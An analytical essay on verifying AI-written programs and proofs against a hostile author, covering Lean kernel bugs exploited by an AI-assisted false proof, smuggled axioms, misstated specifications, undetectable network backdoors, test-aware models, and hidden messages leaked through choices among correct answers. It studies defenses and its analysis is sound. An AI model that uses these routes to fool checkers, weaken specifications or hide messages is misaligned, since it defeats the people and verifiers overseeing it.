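*FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a program that AI agents wrote without anyone reviewing the code. FizzBuzz is a counting game in which players replace multiples of 3 and 5 with words, and programmers compete to print the sequence as fast as possible. The agents' version is 1,053 lines of x86-64 assembly, and one Lean theorem proves that every byte it prints is correct, on any configuration of up to 64 threads. Its slowest run printed 334 gigabytes a second, more than the fastest human-written program managed on the same machine. The agents could try any optimization, because one that changed the output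 would have broken the proof.

However, the agents also built the model of the processor and of Linux that the theorem relies on. That hardly matters for a counting game. In Necula and Lee's scheme the recipient writes that part, which is safer because an author who controls the model can omit from it the one instruction that does the damage.

### Foundational proof-carrying code

In Necula and Lee's scheme, the recipient has to trust the generator as well as the checker. If the generator omitted the condition that line 2 needs, unsafe programs would pass. For realistic languages, the generator is a large program. Andrew Appel of Princeton University, who proposed foundational proof-carrying code in 2001, cited a commercial system whose generator had 23,000 lines of C.

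In Appel's approach, the recipient specifies only a logic, what each processor instruction does, and which steps are unsafe. The author must prove directly that the processor, started on this code with the precondition true, never takes an unsafe step. For the array program, the author must derive the rule "at a branch, prove both sides" from the description of the branch instruction, so the recipient no longer has to trust that rule. Appel's group got the whole trusted base, including the checker, below 2,700 lines.

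This makes the proof longer, because it has to include a justification of its own methods. Claude's theorems about fuzz tests have this form and don't rely on trusting a generator, which is another reason their proofs are so long.

### Why the author's motives don't matter

A checker's answer depends only on the policy, the code and the proof, so a hostile author can't gain anything from a good reputation, a persuasive explanation or a hidden intention. Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof rests on this.

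Ordinary code review offers no such assurance. The Underhanded C Contest showed this by collecting short, readable C programs that looked innocent to a reviewer but did something malicious. Reviewers look for tricks they know about, and a more capable author may know others. This is a serious weakness of constructability, the version of the proposal that relies on people and other models reading the code.

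The assurance holds only for the stated property, though. A packet filter with a valid proof of memory safety could silently discard every packet from one address. A specification that fixes more of the program's behaviour leaves a hostile author less room, but usually not none. (Whether it is the right specification is a separate problem.)

Even when a program meets its specification, an untrusted author tends to have two ways left to cause harm. The first is to exploit any choice the specification leaves open. Suppose a route planner must return a shortest route, and there are typically 16 equally short ones. By choosing among them, the program can send 4 bits to an accomplice who sees the answer. A thousand answers, all correct, can carry 500 bytes, enough for more than a dozen encryption keys. The seL4 team removed such choices from its specification for fear of accidental leaks, and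 an author who wanted a leak would look for them.

The checker also can't catch problems that depend on anything the machine model omits. Necula and Lee left out caches, interrupts and timing because a complete model of the Alpha processor would have been too complex to trust. A program that passed their checker could still signal what it had read by running faster or slower.

### When the checker is wrong

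All of this assumes that the checker works. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero wrote in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (May 2026) that Lean's kernel checks every proof in their system, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness", but two months later someone used AI to compromise it.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that a three-line program that halves and triples numbers stops for every starting number. Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. But the proof was invalid, and on July 28 Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. An author could have used the same trick to "prove" that any program meets any specification. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after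 Gopinathan's report (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. To handle these, the kernel makes a specialised copy of the container type, here a list just for trees. If the container had a parameter that none of its contents used, the copy omitted it. The kernel checked only the copy, so it never checked the value supplied for that parameter. An attacker could supply an ill-formed value and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's ordinary input language would have caught this, so the attacker had to use metaprogramming (code that generates other code) to pass the definition straight to the kernel.

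nanoda did check that parameter. It had an unrelated bug, however, and Kumar's proof was built so that the part Lean ignored was something nanoda wrongly accepted. The current version of nanoda already had a fix, but the one that passed the proof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He argues that storing proofs for a second checker is a constant burden, and that the second checker may fail too. He prefers a smaller kernel that derives complicated data types from a few simple principles.

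The towing comparison became less convincing within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. No published proof had relied on those mistakes, so Paulson's observation about the historical record still holds. But for anyone worried about a hostile author, the bugs an attacker could have used matter more than that record.

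Still, independent checkers protect less well against attackers than against accidents. An honest mistake gets through only if both checkers fail at the same place, but an attacker can find a different weakness in each and combine them in a single proof like Kumar's. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding a usable bug in each of five unrelated checkers, the chance of fooling all five is 1 in 100,000. But checkers are often related. One called lean4lean had copied the official kernel's treatment of these data types, including the bug.

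### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean's developers therefore applied the same method to the checker. In October 2026 Lean began to ship with con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first Lean checker written in Lean and proven consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of `False`. Con-leche is still fast, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checking Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

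Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, although bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. To get a deliberately flawed con-leche past this check, Claude would also have had to find a kernel bug that let through a false theorem about it. Other checkers can recheck the theorem. The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

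Con-leche depends on a compiler and runtime that remain unverified, and fuzzing has found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Breitner responded by having AI translate con-leche into Rust and proving that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An attacker would now need to find matching bugs in two unrelated compilers or runtimes. One command runs a proof through all of Lean's bundled checkers inside a sandbox.

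When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 Lean checkers and has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. That is reassuring about present models, but the proposal is meant to work even when the AI writing the program would try to exploit such bugs.

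### Added axioms

A misleading proof can also pass without any bug in the kernel. Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, including "this program never crashes", and then prove a theorem from it in one line. The kernel accepts the theorem because it follows from the axiom. A reviewer can detect this by having Lean list the axioms a theorem uses. Nearly all mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any others in the list need an explanation.

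People who look only for the tick that marks a finished proof can miss an extra axiom. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits showed that Lean 4.33.1 marked a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The proof exploited a fault in a function that cuts up strings, not in the kernel, and the list of axioms it used revealed an extra one.

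The useful rule for checking a proof's list of axioms is that nothing outside the standard three may appear. Requiring an exact match with an earlier list can reject a good proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that uses two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, though the file had not changed. A tool called comparator enforces such a rule and also confirms that the theorem is the one in a reference file, so an author can't substitute an easier one. But comparator relies on the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the July bug got past comparator as well.

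### What it costs to check a very large proof

Necula and Lee's checks took milliseconds. In August 2026 Claude agents wrote a Lean proof, about 13 million lines long, of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, to look at the proof.

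Buzzard put the files in a sandbox because building a Lean project runs code written by its author, which could in principle delete everything on the machine. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled there and passed comparator. It is about five times as long as Mathlib but took nearly 20 times as long to build, according to Buzzard's earlier post, Xena's *FLT* (2026).

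Buzzard also looked for cheating. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, reports that he asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100, and he read them himself. They defined a harmless shortcut for writing proofs. Checking these lines made sense because an attacker could exploit the July bug only through metaprogramming.

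Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on such a machine. That is about 560 core-hours, or roughly $28 at five cents per core-hour. Writing the proof took about six billion tokens, which The Next Web prices at $300,000. Checking the proof was therefore still around ten thousand times cheaper than finding it, as the proposal requires. However, a lack of memory, not money, stopped Buzzard at first, and a recipient without access to a large machine would have had to trust someone else's report of the result.

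The AI also has little reason to make its proofs quick to check. Around a fifth of the lines in Claude's proof files repeat declarations from elsewhere in the project, and about 11,700 files raise or remove Lean's normal limits on computation. A hostile AI could send a valid-looking proof that would take centuries to check. The recipient can refuse anything that exceeds a time limit, but this would also reject some safe programs.

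Large proofs also need maintenance. Moving this one from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of its 29,511 main proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. Fixes to the checker come in new releases, so a recipient who wants them will probably have to do some of this work or find someone who can.

A program a hundred times the size of seL4 might need 1.65 billion lines of proof. At the same rate, the Fermat machine would take about a month to build that proof. That would be a tolerable delay before putting an important system into use, and several machines could share the work. But existing tools are not ready for this, and the largest proofs are currently the hardest to check independently. De Moura says that the present way of passing proofs to external checkers doesn't scale to proofs this large, which will need more compact formats and a way to recheck only what has changed.

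### Testing a network from an untrusted source

Someone who receives a large trained network from an untrusted author has much less evidence to judge it by. Verifiers can settle narrow questions about modestly sized networks, but the best available evidence about most of what a language model does comes from testing it.

Testing can give a useful guarantee against accidental failures. If n randomly chosen tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a program that failed at that rate would pass all n tests with probability (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is about 5%. For a million passed tests, this bound is about three in a million, and it applies only to inputs like those tested.

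A hostile author can ensure that the dangerous inputs are unlike those in the tests. Suppose a language model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^50 such sequences, so even a trillion tests would almost certainly miss it. The precision of the arithmetic can also be the trigger, as in Szász and colleagues' altered digit reader, so a tester with the wrong hardware could run every possible picture and find nothing. A capable model that can recognise a test may also behave well until the tests are over.

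In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a neural network a backdoor that testing can't feasibly find. The network misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which only the trainer can produce. Finding such an input by testing would be as hard as forging the signature. For some simple kinds of network, reading the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor either.

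The checker would catch the same trap in the array program. If the program's author added a branch that reads a forbidden address only when i equals one particular 64-bit number, the generator would produce a condition for that branch as it does for the others. That condition would be false, so no author could prove it.

If the rare branch returned a wrong number instead of reading a forbidden address, it would not violate the memory-safety policy. The recipient would again have to rely on testing the program and reading its code, and the AI that wrote it would have known this.

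## What must the specification say, and who checks it?

A checked proof protects people only against what its specification forbids, so someone has to write down what to forbid. Some requirements are much harder to write down than others. Consider a pump that gives a hospital patient painkillers through a drip, and four requirements for its software, from the easiest to specify to the hardest:

| Requirement | For the pump | What someone must define | Systems with a proof of this kind |
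|---|---|---|---|
| Never crashes | The software keeps running whatever the sensors report | The processor and operating system | Packet filters, open-source libraries |
| Matches a reference | The dose always equals the result of the formula in the manual | The formula | CompCert, seL4, the FizzBuzz program |
| Keeps a secret | Nobody who reads the hospital's network traffic can learn the dose | What an attacker can see, do and compute | seL4, the Signal test program |
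| Causes no harm | The pump never injures the patient | The patient's body, the illness, other drugs, the staff | None |

"Never crashes" means the same thing for every program. Checking a program against a reference requires someone to find or write one for that particular program, although a suitable one often already exists. A proof of secrecy covers only the attackers that someone thought to describe.

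Harm is harder to specify because a dose that relieves one patient can stop another's breathing, and nobody can tell the two cases apart without facts about the patient. An engineer would probably settle for a limit, such as 5 millilitres an hour, which is about as easy to prove as the bound on the motor controller. The limit rules out the worst accidents but may still allow a dose that would kill a small child.

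Some proofs cover limited aspects of physical behavior. Control engineers prove that an aircraft or robot stays inside a safe region, given equations for how it moves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes writing such specifications as routine. These proofs concern a few measurable quantities, such as position and speed, whose physics people understand well.

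### Few systems have a natural specification

Mike Dodds of the research company Galois doubts that easier proofs would change this pattern much. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, he argues that producing a fully verified version of the compiler GCC within a year would be absurdly expensive, but that people know how to do it because CompCert, a verified C compiler, already exists. He argues that nobody could even start on a verified web browser, because nobody can formally define what a browser is.

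Dodds thinks useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about, describe what happens at a clear boundary, have the agreement of designers and users, and stay much the same as the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, but Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

The PDF document format is hard to specify formally, even though it has a published standard and billions of devices can open it. Users blame the reader program when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it differently. For most files in a large collection, nobody can say whether they are good or bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, but it neither matched what real readers do nor settled what they should do.

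Commercial clients are no easier. They may hand over two slides or 7,000 pages of prose as a specification. When Dodds reports that the system doesn't match the document, they often answer that the mismatch doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago.

Dodds predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck for lack of specifications. The AI-written proofs of 2026 fit this prediction so far, since they mostly covered parsers, compression code and cryptography. However, the argument is mainly about complete specifications. Nobody can fully specify a browser, but it is still sensible to try to prove that a page from one site cannot read the passwords saved for another. Dodds accepts that most systems have some core that obeys a formal specification, and that the specifications that seem natural today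 took half a century of work. So the argument is stronger against proving that an AI system does its whole job well than against proving that it never does certain definable things.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Even a natural specification can be wrong in edge cases. A distributed database keeps copies of its data on several servers so that the data survives if one fails. The servers must agree on the order of changes even if messages arrive late, twice or never, and programmers often make mistakes in the protocols for this.

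Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, ran the systems with a tool that duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors, and checked whether each bug in one system occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

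None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. A one-year sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The unverified systems were bigger and had many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the result still suggests that the proofs kept bugs out of the protocols.

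Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang.

- Verdi assumed that reading from the network once would return a whole request. When a request arrived in pieces, the server crashed.
- Verdi emptied its old backup file before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment lost data.
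- Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its code used a way of sending messages that can lose or repeat them. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one.
- Verdi's verified code could itself run out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use.

Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. A second fault made the build tool overlook such crashes and report success. Together, these faults could cause any program to be reported as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. The part of the verifier that does the logical reasoning was not at fault.

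The last two bugs were in specifications. One of Chapar's example programs read a message saying that a photo had been uploaded, and should then have checked that the photo was there. Instead, it checked for the message again, so the check could never fail.

IronFleet's bug was subtler. If a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, and the servers should still carry out the request only once. Otherwise, a customer who asks to withdraw £100 might lose £200. IronFleet's code handled repeats correctly, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the handling of repeats by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification.

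IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this, and that the property they set out to prove did not, as they understood it, require carrying out each request only once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Their answer is fair, but it shows that two groups of experts expected different things from the same specification.

The episode also suggests two ways to test a specification. The first is to break the program on purpose and check whether the verifier rejects it. The researchers built a tool that disables random pieces of code, and it rediscovered the IronFleet gap after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function targeted. The second is to prove consequences of the specification and check whether they are acceptable. From the specifications of IronFleet and a simple counter, the researchers proved that a single "add one" request could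 leave the counter at any value. Someone who would never notice a missing clause in the specification might well notice that result. Both methods require a lot of proving, which AI should make much less work.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. An error in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error, and accidental errors rarely match. But if one AI writes both the code and the specification, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and a hostile AI can deliberately put matching errors in both.

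### Misstated theorems

Mathematicians have the same problem with formal statements. On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean accepts the line as a definition because a definition can express a false statement. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake. But Lean would accept a proof that the statement is false. Someone who heard only that Lean had verified a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be badly misled, even though every step of the proof was correct.

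Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave an AI the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI translated the claim into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the condition is never met and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one. A program specification can fail in the same way if it applies only to inputs that satisfy certain conditions and no input satisfies them.

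Experts can usually catch such slips in a short statement, but some statements depend on a great many definitions. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem when Buzzard was writing, takes over 10,000 lines to state in Lean, on top of the standard library. When the company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the file with the theorem's statement imported over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest definitions carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

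That evidence is stronger than it may sound. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list, so if a faulty definition removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But this test would not catch a definition that let too much onto the list. Such evidence is weaker for programs, because mathematicians already knew what the classification ought to be, whereas a program's author can change the program until it meets a faulty specification.

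Readers can also think a sound proof establishes a claim that it doesn't. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, so a reader who assumed it did would be responsible for the mistake.

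### Can AI write the specification, or check it?

If people find specifications hard to write and tedious to read, they will ask AI to do both. Tolmach and Klaus collected several 2026 tests of this, and the results are much weaker than those for proofs.

SysMoBench tests how well AI models can describe real distributed systems in TLA+, a language for specifying such designs. Nearly all the descriptions followed the rules of the language, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When asked to specify a database called etcd, Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd itself. In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning, so about a third of the accepted statements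 were wrong.

AI auditors can help check specifications, but they miss some errors. When language models wrote specifications for Rust programs in Verus, some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Other models, acting as judges, missed a quarter of these failures. A second judge would catch some of the failures the first missed, but probably fewer than if their errors were independent, because similar models tend to overlook similar things.

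These figures may quickly become outdated, as the early scores for proofs did. But a model learning to write proofs gets reliable feedback from the checker on every attempt, while no program can reliably check whether a specification matches what somebody wanted. Training can even make specifications worse if a model is rewarded whenever a proof goes through, because weakening the statement to be proved is often easier than fixing the program.

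People therefore still have to do the final check. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. AI can help by looking for surprising consequences, hidden assumptions and bad programs that would meet the specification. A person can judge each example without trusting the AI that found it, but the AI might withhold the worst one.

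### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed plan for specifying harm comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Tegmark and Omohundro. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable in terms of that model;
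- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, to show that the system meets the specification if the model is right.

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where it can. For the drip pump, the model might describe how the drug's level in the blood depends on past doses, across the full range of patients the hospital expects to treat. The specification might require a less than one in ten million chance that a patient's breathing falls below a certain rate. The AI that chooses the doses could still be a trained network that nobody understands.

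"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator that is itself an unexplained network ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited are in the middle, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank above them. At the top, no world model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. CompCert's theorem comes close, since it depends on nothing outside the program except the processor.

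The ranking of specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges up to a formula for everything people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard the upper end is. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a detailed model of what people do with advice. Requiring instead that it never give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about whether anyone has been harmed in borderline cases. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of a concept like harm must be incomplete. That seems right, but an incomplete specification can still rule out a lot of harmful behavior.

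A guarantee also has to allow for errors in the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how with a simple formula. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the AI provably stays safe for n steps if the model is right. Then it stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If the pump makes one decision a minute, a week has 10,080 steps. With ε at one in 10,000, the guarantee for the week is only about 36%. To reach 99%, ε must be around one in a million. The rule for passed tests puts the failure rate below 3/n after n successes, so showing this by observation would take three million minutes without an error, or nearly six years, and the result would hold only for patients like those observed. Better theory or running several pumps at once could shorten this. The proof is still only as good as the evidence for ε, most of which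 has to come from ordinary science and testing.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Two people criticized this plan in 2024: Andrew Dickson, in an essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024). Omohundro answered both, as did Nora Ammann, another member of the group, who wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

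Dickson argues that any proof will describe a severely simplified picture of reality. For example, engineers verified software aboard the Mars lander that carried the Perseverance rover, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" doesn't specify the exact temperature, but it may be all the proof needs. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. The main controller then needs a much weaker guarantee, that over the next couple of steps it never enters a state the backup can't recover from.

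Ammann is right that exactness is unnecessary, and the backup design cleverly shrinks the specification. But the statement about 50 degrees still has to be true, and no proof checker can confirm that. Ammann's own example of a successful simplified model, from a table-tennis robot, has no certified limit on its error. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct such a cautious model of human psychology. In the post, Ammann largely concedes this point, describing chatbots as a poor fit and recommending the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science and little chaos. Ammann's argument is stronger than Dickson's for grids but weaker for systems that mainly talk to people.

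Dickson also thought the plan's supporters were promising a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe and Ammann both answer that the specification can include a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. The definition from Dalrymple and colleagues allows this, so the objection doesn't apply to their paper. It is a stronger objection to the earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro, which presented proof as the only safe path.

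**DNA synthesis.** Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that machines for making DNA should provably refuse to make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, and said it would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that they had meant a simpler proof, which would show that the machine makes only sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board.

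This answer works because it replaces a specification about harm with one about matching a reference. The board still has to judge what is harmful, including what someone could assemble from several permitted pieces, and researchers would have to wait for its approval.

Ammann proposes a more ambitious check to show that a virus can't infect people. It would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious model. But the check must never miss a real match, and current methods for predicting how proteins bind give estimates without guaranteed error limits. The check would also pass a virus that kills only wheat. Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard for now.

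Hatfield-Dodds's most general complaint is that a world model only moves the difficulty, since someone must still show that the model fits reality, so researchers might as well study the threats directly. Ammann and Dalrymple's group respond that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that with theirs the assumptions are at least written down for others to inspect. That is an advantage when the model is short enough to read, but hardly anyone will inspect one that runs to hundreds of thousands of AI-written lines, as the definitions behind some recent theorems do.

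Dalrymple's group also argues that an AI capable enough to carry out a dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so a good enough model of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the model might exist only as weights that nobody can read. An attacker also needs just one plan that works, which takes much less knowledge than bounding everything that could go wrong.

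Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people can stay safe by building AI tools that answer questions and never act. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding the answers to a robot, and a proof about the tool would not cover that loop. Omohundro proposes building the check into the robot or laboratory machine, so that it rejects any command that lacks a proof. But he also expects that small models running on phones may soon be able to do harm, so a great many machines would need such a check.

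**Hidden messages.** A route planner could leak information through its choice among equally short routes. To prevent this, Ammann would also require a proof that the answer is the only one the specification allows. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which leaks at most one bit per question. Over a thousand questions, that adds up to as much as 125 bytes, enough for three encryption keys, but leaking that much would mean declining about half the questions, which would soon attract attention. The larger drawback is that such a proof is possible only if the specification fully determines the answer. A tie-breaking rule is enough for routes, but nobody can write a specification that allows only one answer to a request for medical advice.

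Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, which he considered harder, and the results since then support him. Ammann's reply depended on AI assistants that help experts write models for people to audit, and such assistants now exist in some form. But a score of 46% for agreement with real code, which can be read directly, is not encouraging for models of power grids or human bodies, which can't be read that way.

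### Where the UK programme stands

Britain has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 through ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with a "gatekeeper" that checks each output against a world model and a specification.

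The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it dropped its plan to fund a team to train specialised AI for this work because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same skills anyway. The £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. In May 2026, Ammann, then the programme's director, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

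Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a budget of £59 million and an open call for cybersecurity projects. Several of the theory projects have closed, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

The programme still includes grid control and clinical trials among its longer-term targets, and it still funds work on modelling uncertain physical systems. But its first practical goal has changed from preventing harm in the world to matching references and keeping attackers out, where proofs already succeed. This is a sensible use of the money, but it means the programme is unlikely to show by 2027 whether a gatekeeper could make a highly capable AI safe.

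### What a program adds when the specification is missing

A missing specification is as much a problem for verifying programs as for verifying neural networks. If we rewrote a trained network as a million lines of readable code, we would still need a definition of harm to check the code against.

A program can, however, make smaller properties easier to state. Suppose the drip pump's software stores the weight the nurse enters in a variable called `weight` and has a function called `open_valve`. An engineer can then require that the dose calculation use `weight` and that only `open_valve` can start the flow. If a trained network turns sensor readings directly into valve commands, the engineer can still limit its hourly total, because that concerns only its outputs. But "the weight it used" may not refer to anything specific inside the network, so researchers would first have to find out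 whether and where the network represents weight.

The same applies to the chatbot that should never give advice it believes to be harmful. Suppose an explicit program calculates `p_harm`, its estimate of the chance that a piece of advice will hurt someone, before sending it. "Never send advice unless `p_harm` is below 0.001" is a precise property, and a verifier could prove it without any definition of harm.

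Naming a variable `p_harm` does not guarantee that it holds the program's best estimate of the probability of harm. A hostile author could set it to zero every time, or keep a more accurate estimate under another name and act on that. The recipient would also need to check, for example, that `p_harm` always comes from a model that people have reviewed, and that the program has no other route to the send command. Reviewers would still have to judge whether that model estimates harm well, but they would at least know which part of the program to examine.

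An AI has no particular reason to write programs with meaningfully named parts. It could write a million lines with meaningless names and spread the program's estimate of harm over thousands of variables. The checker would still accept a proof that the program never crashes. A recipient who wants named parts has to ask for them in the specification.

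## Can explicit programs do what networks do?

A checked proof is useful only if the program can do the job. For many current uses of AI, such as holding a conversation or recognising a face, nobody has written an explicit program that comes close to a trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that machine translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. But they think this advantage comes from how networks learn, and that a program could replace the network after training.

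### Learning and running

Training a network is a search for good weights. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, so gradient descent can calculate which way to move every weight to reduce the error. A search for a good program has no such guidance. Changing `<` to `>` may fix a program or ruin it, and an error in the output rarely shows which character to change. Trying every possibility is impractical even for tiny programs, since 30 symbols can form about 3.5 × 10^29 strings of 20 characters.

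After training, this advantage no longer matters, because running a network is just arithmetic, which ordinary software can also do in parallel. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution," and therefore expect no loss of performance from replacing a network with a program that does the same thing. They also expect occasional gains, because older methods beat networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known points in a few dimensions. The motor controller's one-line program, for instance, avoids the rounding errors of the equivalent network.

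The argument shows that some program can match any given network. But one such program is the short piece of code that runs the network from its weights, and it is as hard to understand as the network. The proposal needs a program that does the job through steps people can state. The argument doesn't show that such a program is short enough to write, or that anyone could find it.

### How much could an AI write down?

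There are two ways to look for such a program. An AI could write down what it knows, as a physicist does when she turns the law of gravity into a simulation. Or another AI could study the trained network's weights and work out what program they implement.

Writing down one's own skills seems difficult. Humans are the only species that does it well, so Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code. By then, they note, it may be too late for the method to prevent a disaster.

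Tegmark was more hopeful in his 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He pointed out that cats can't code, while people can code a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectured that a larger share of a network's knowledge can be extracted as the network becomes more intelligent. If he is right, the most capable networks would be the easiest to replace with programs.

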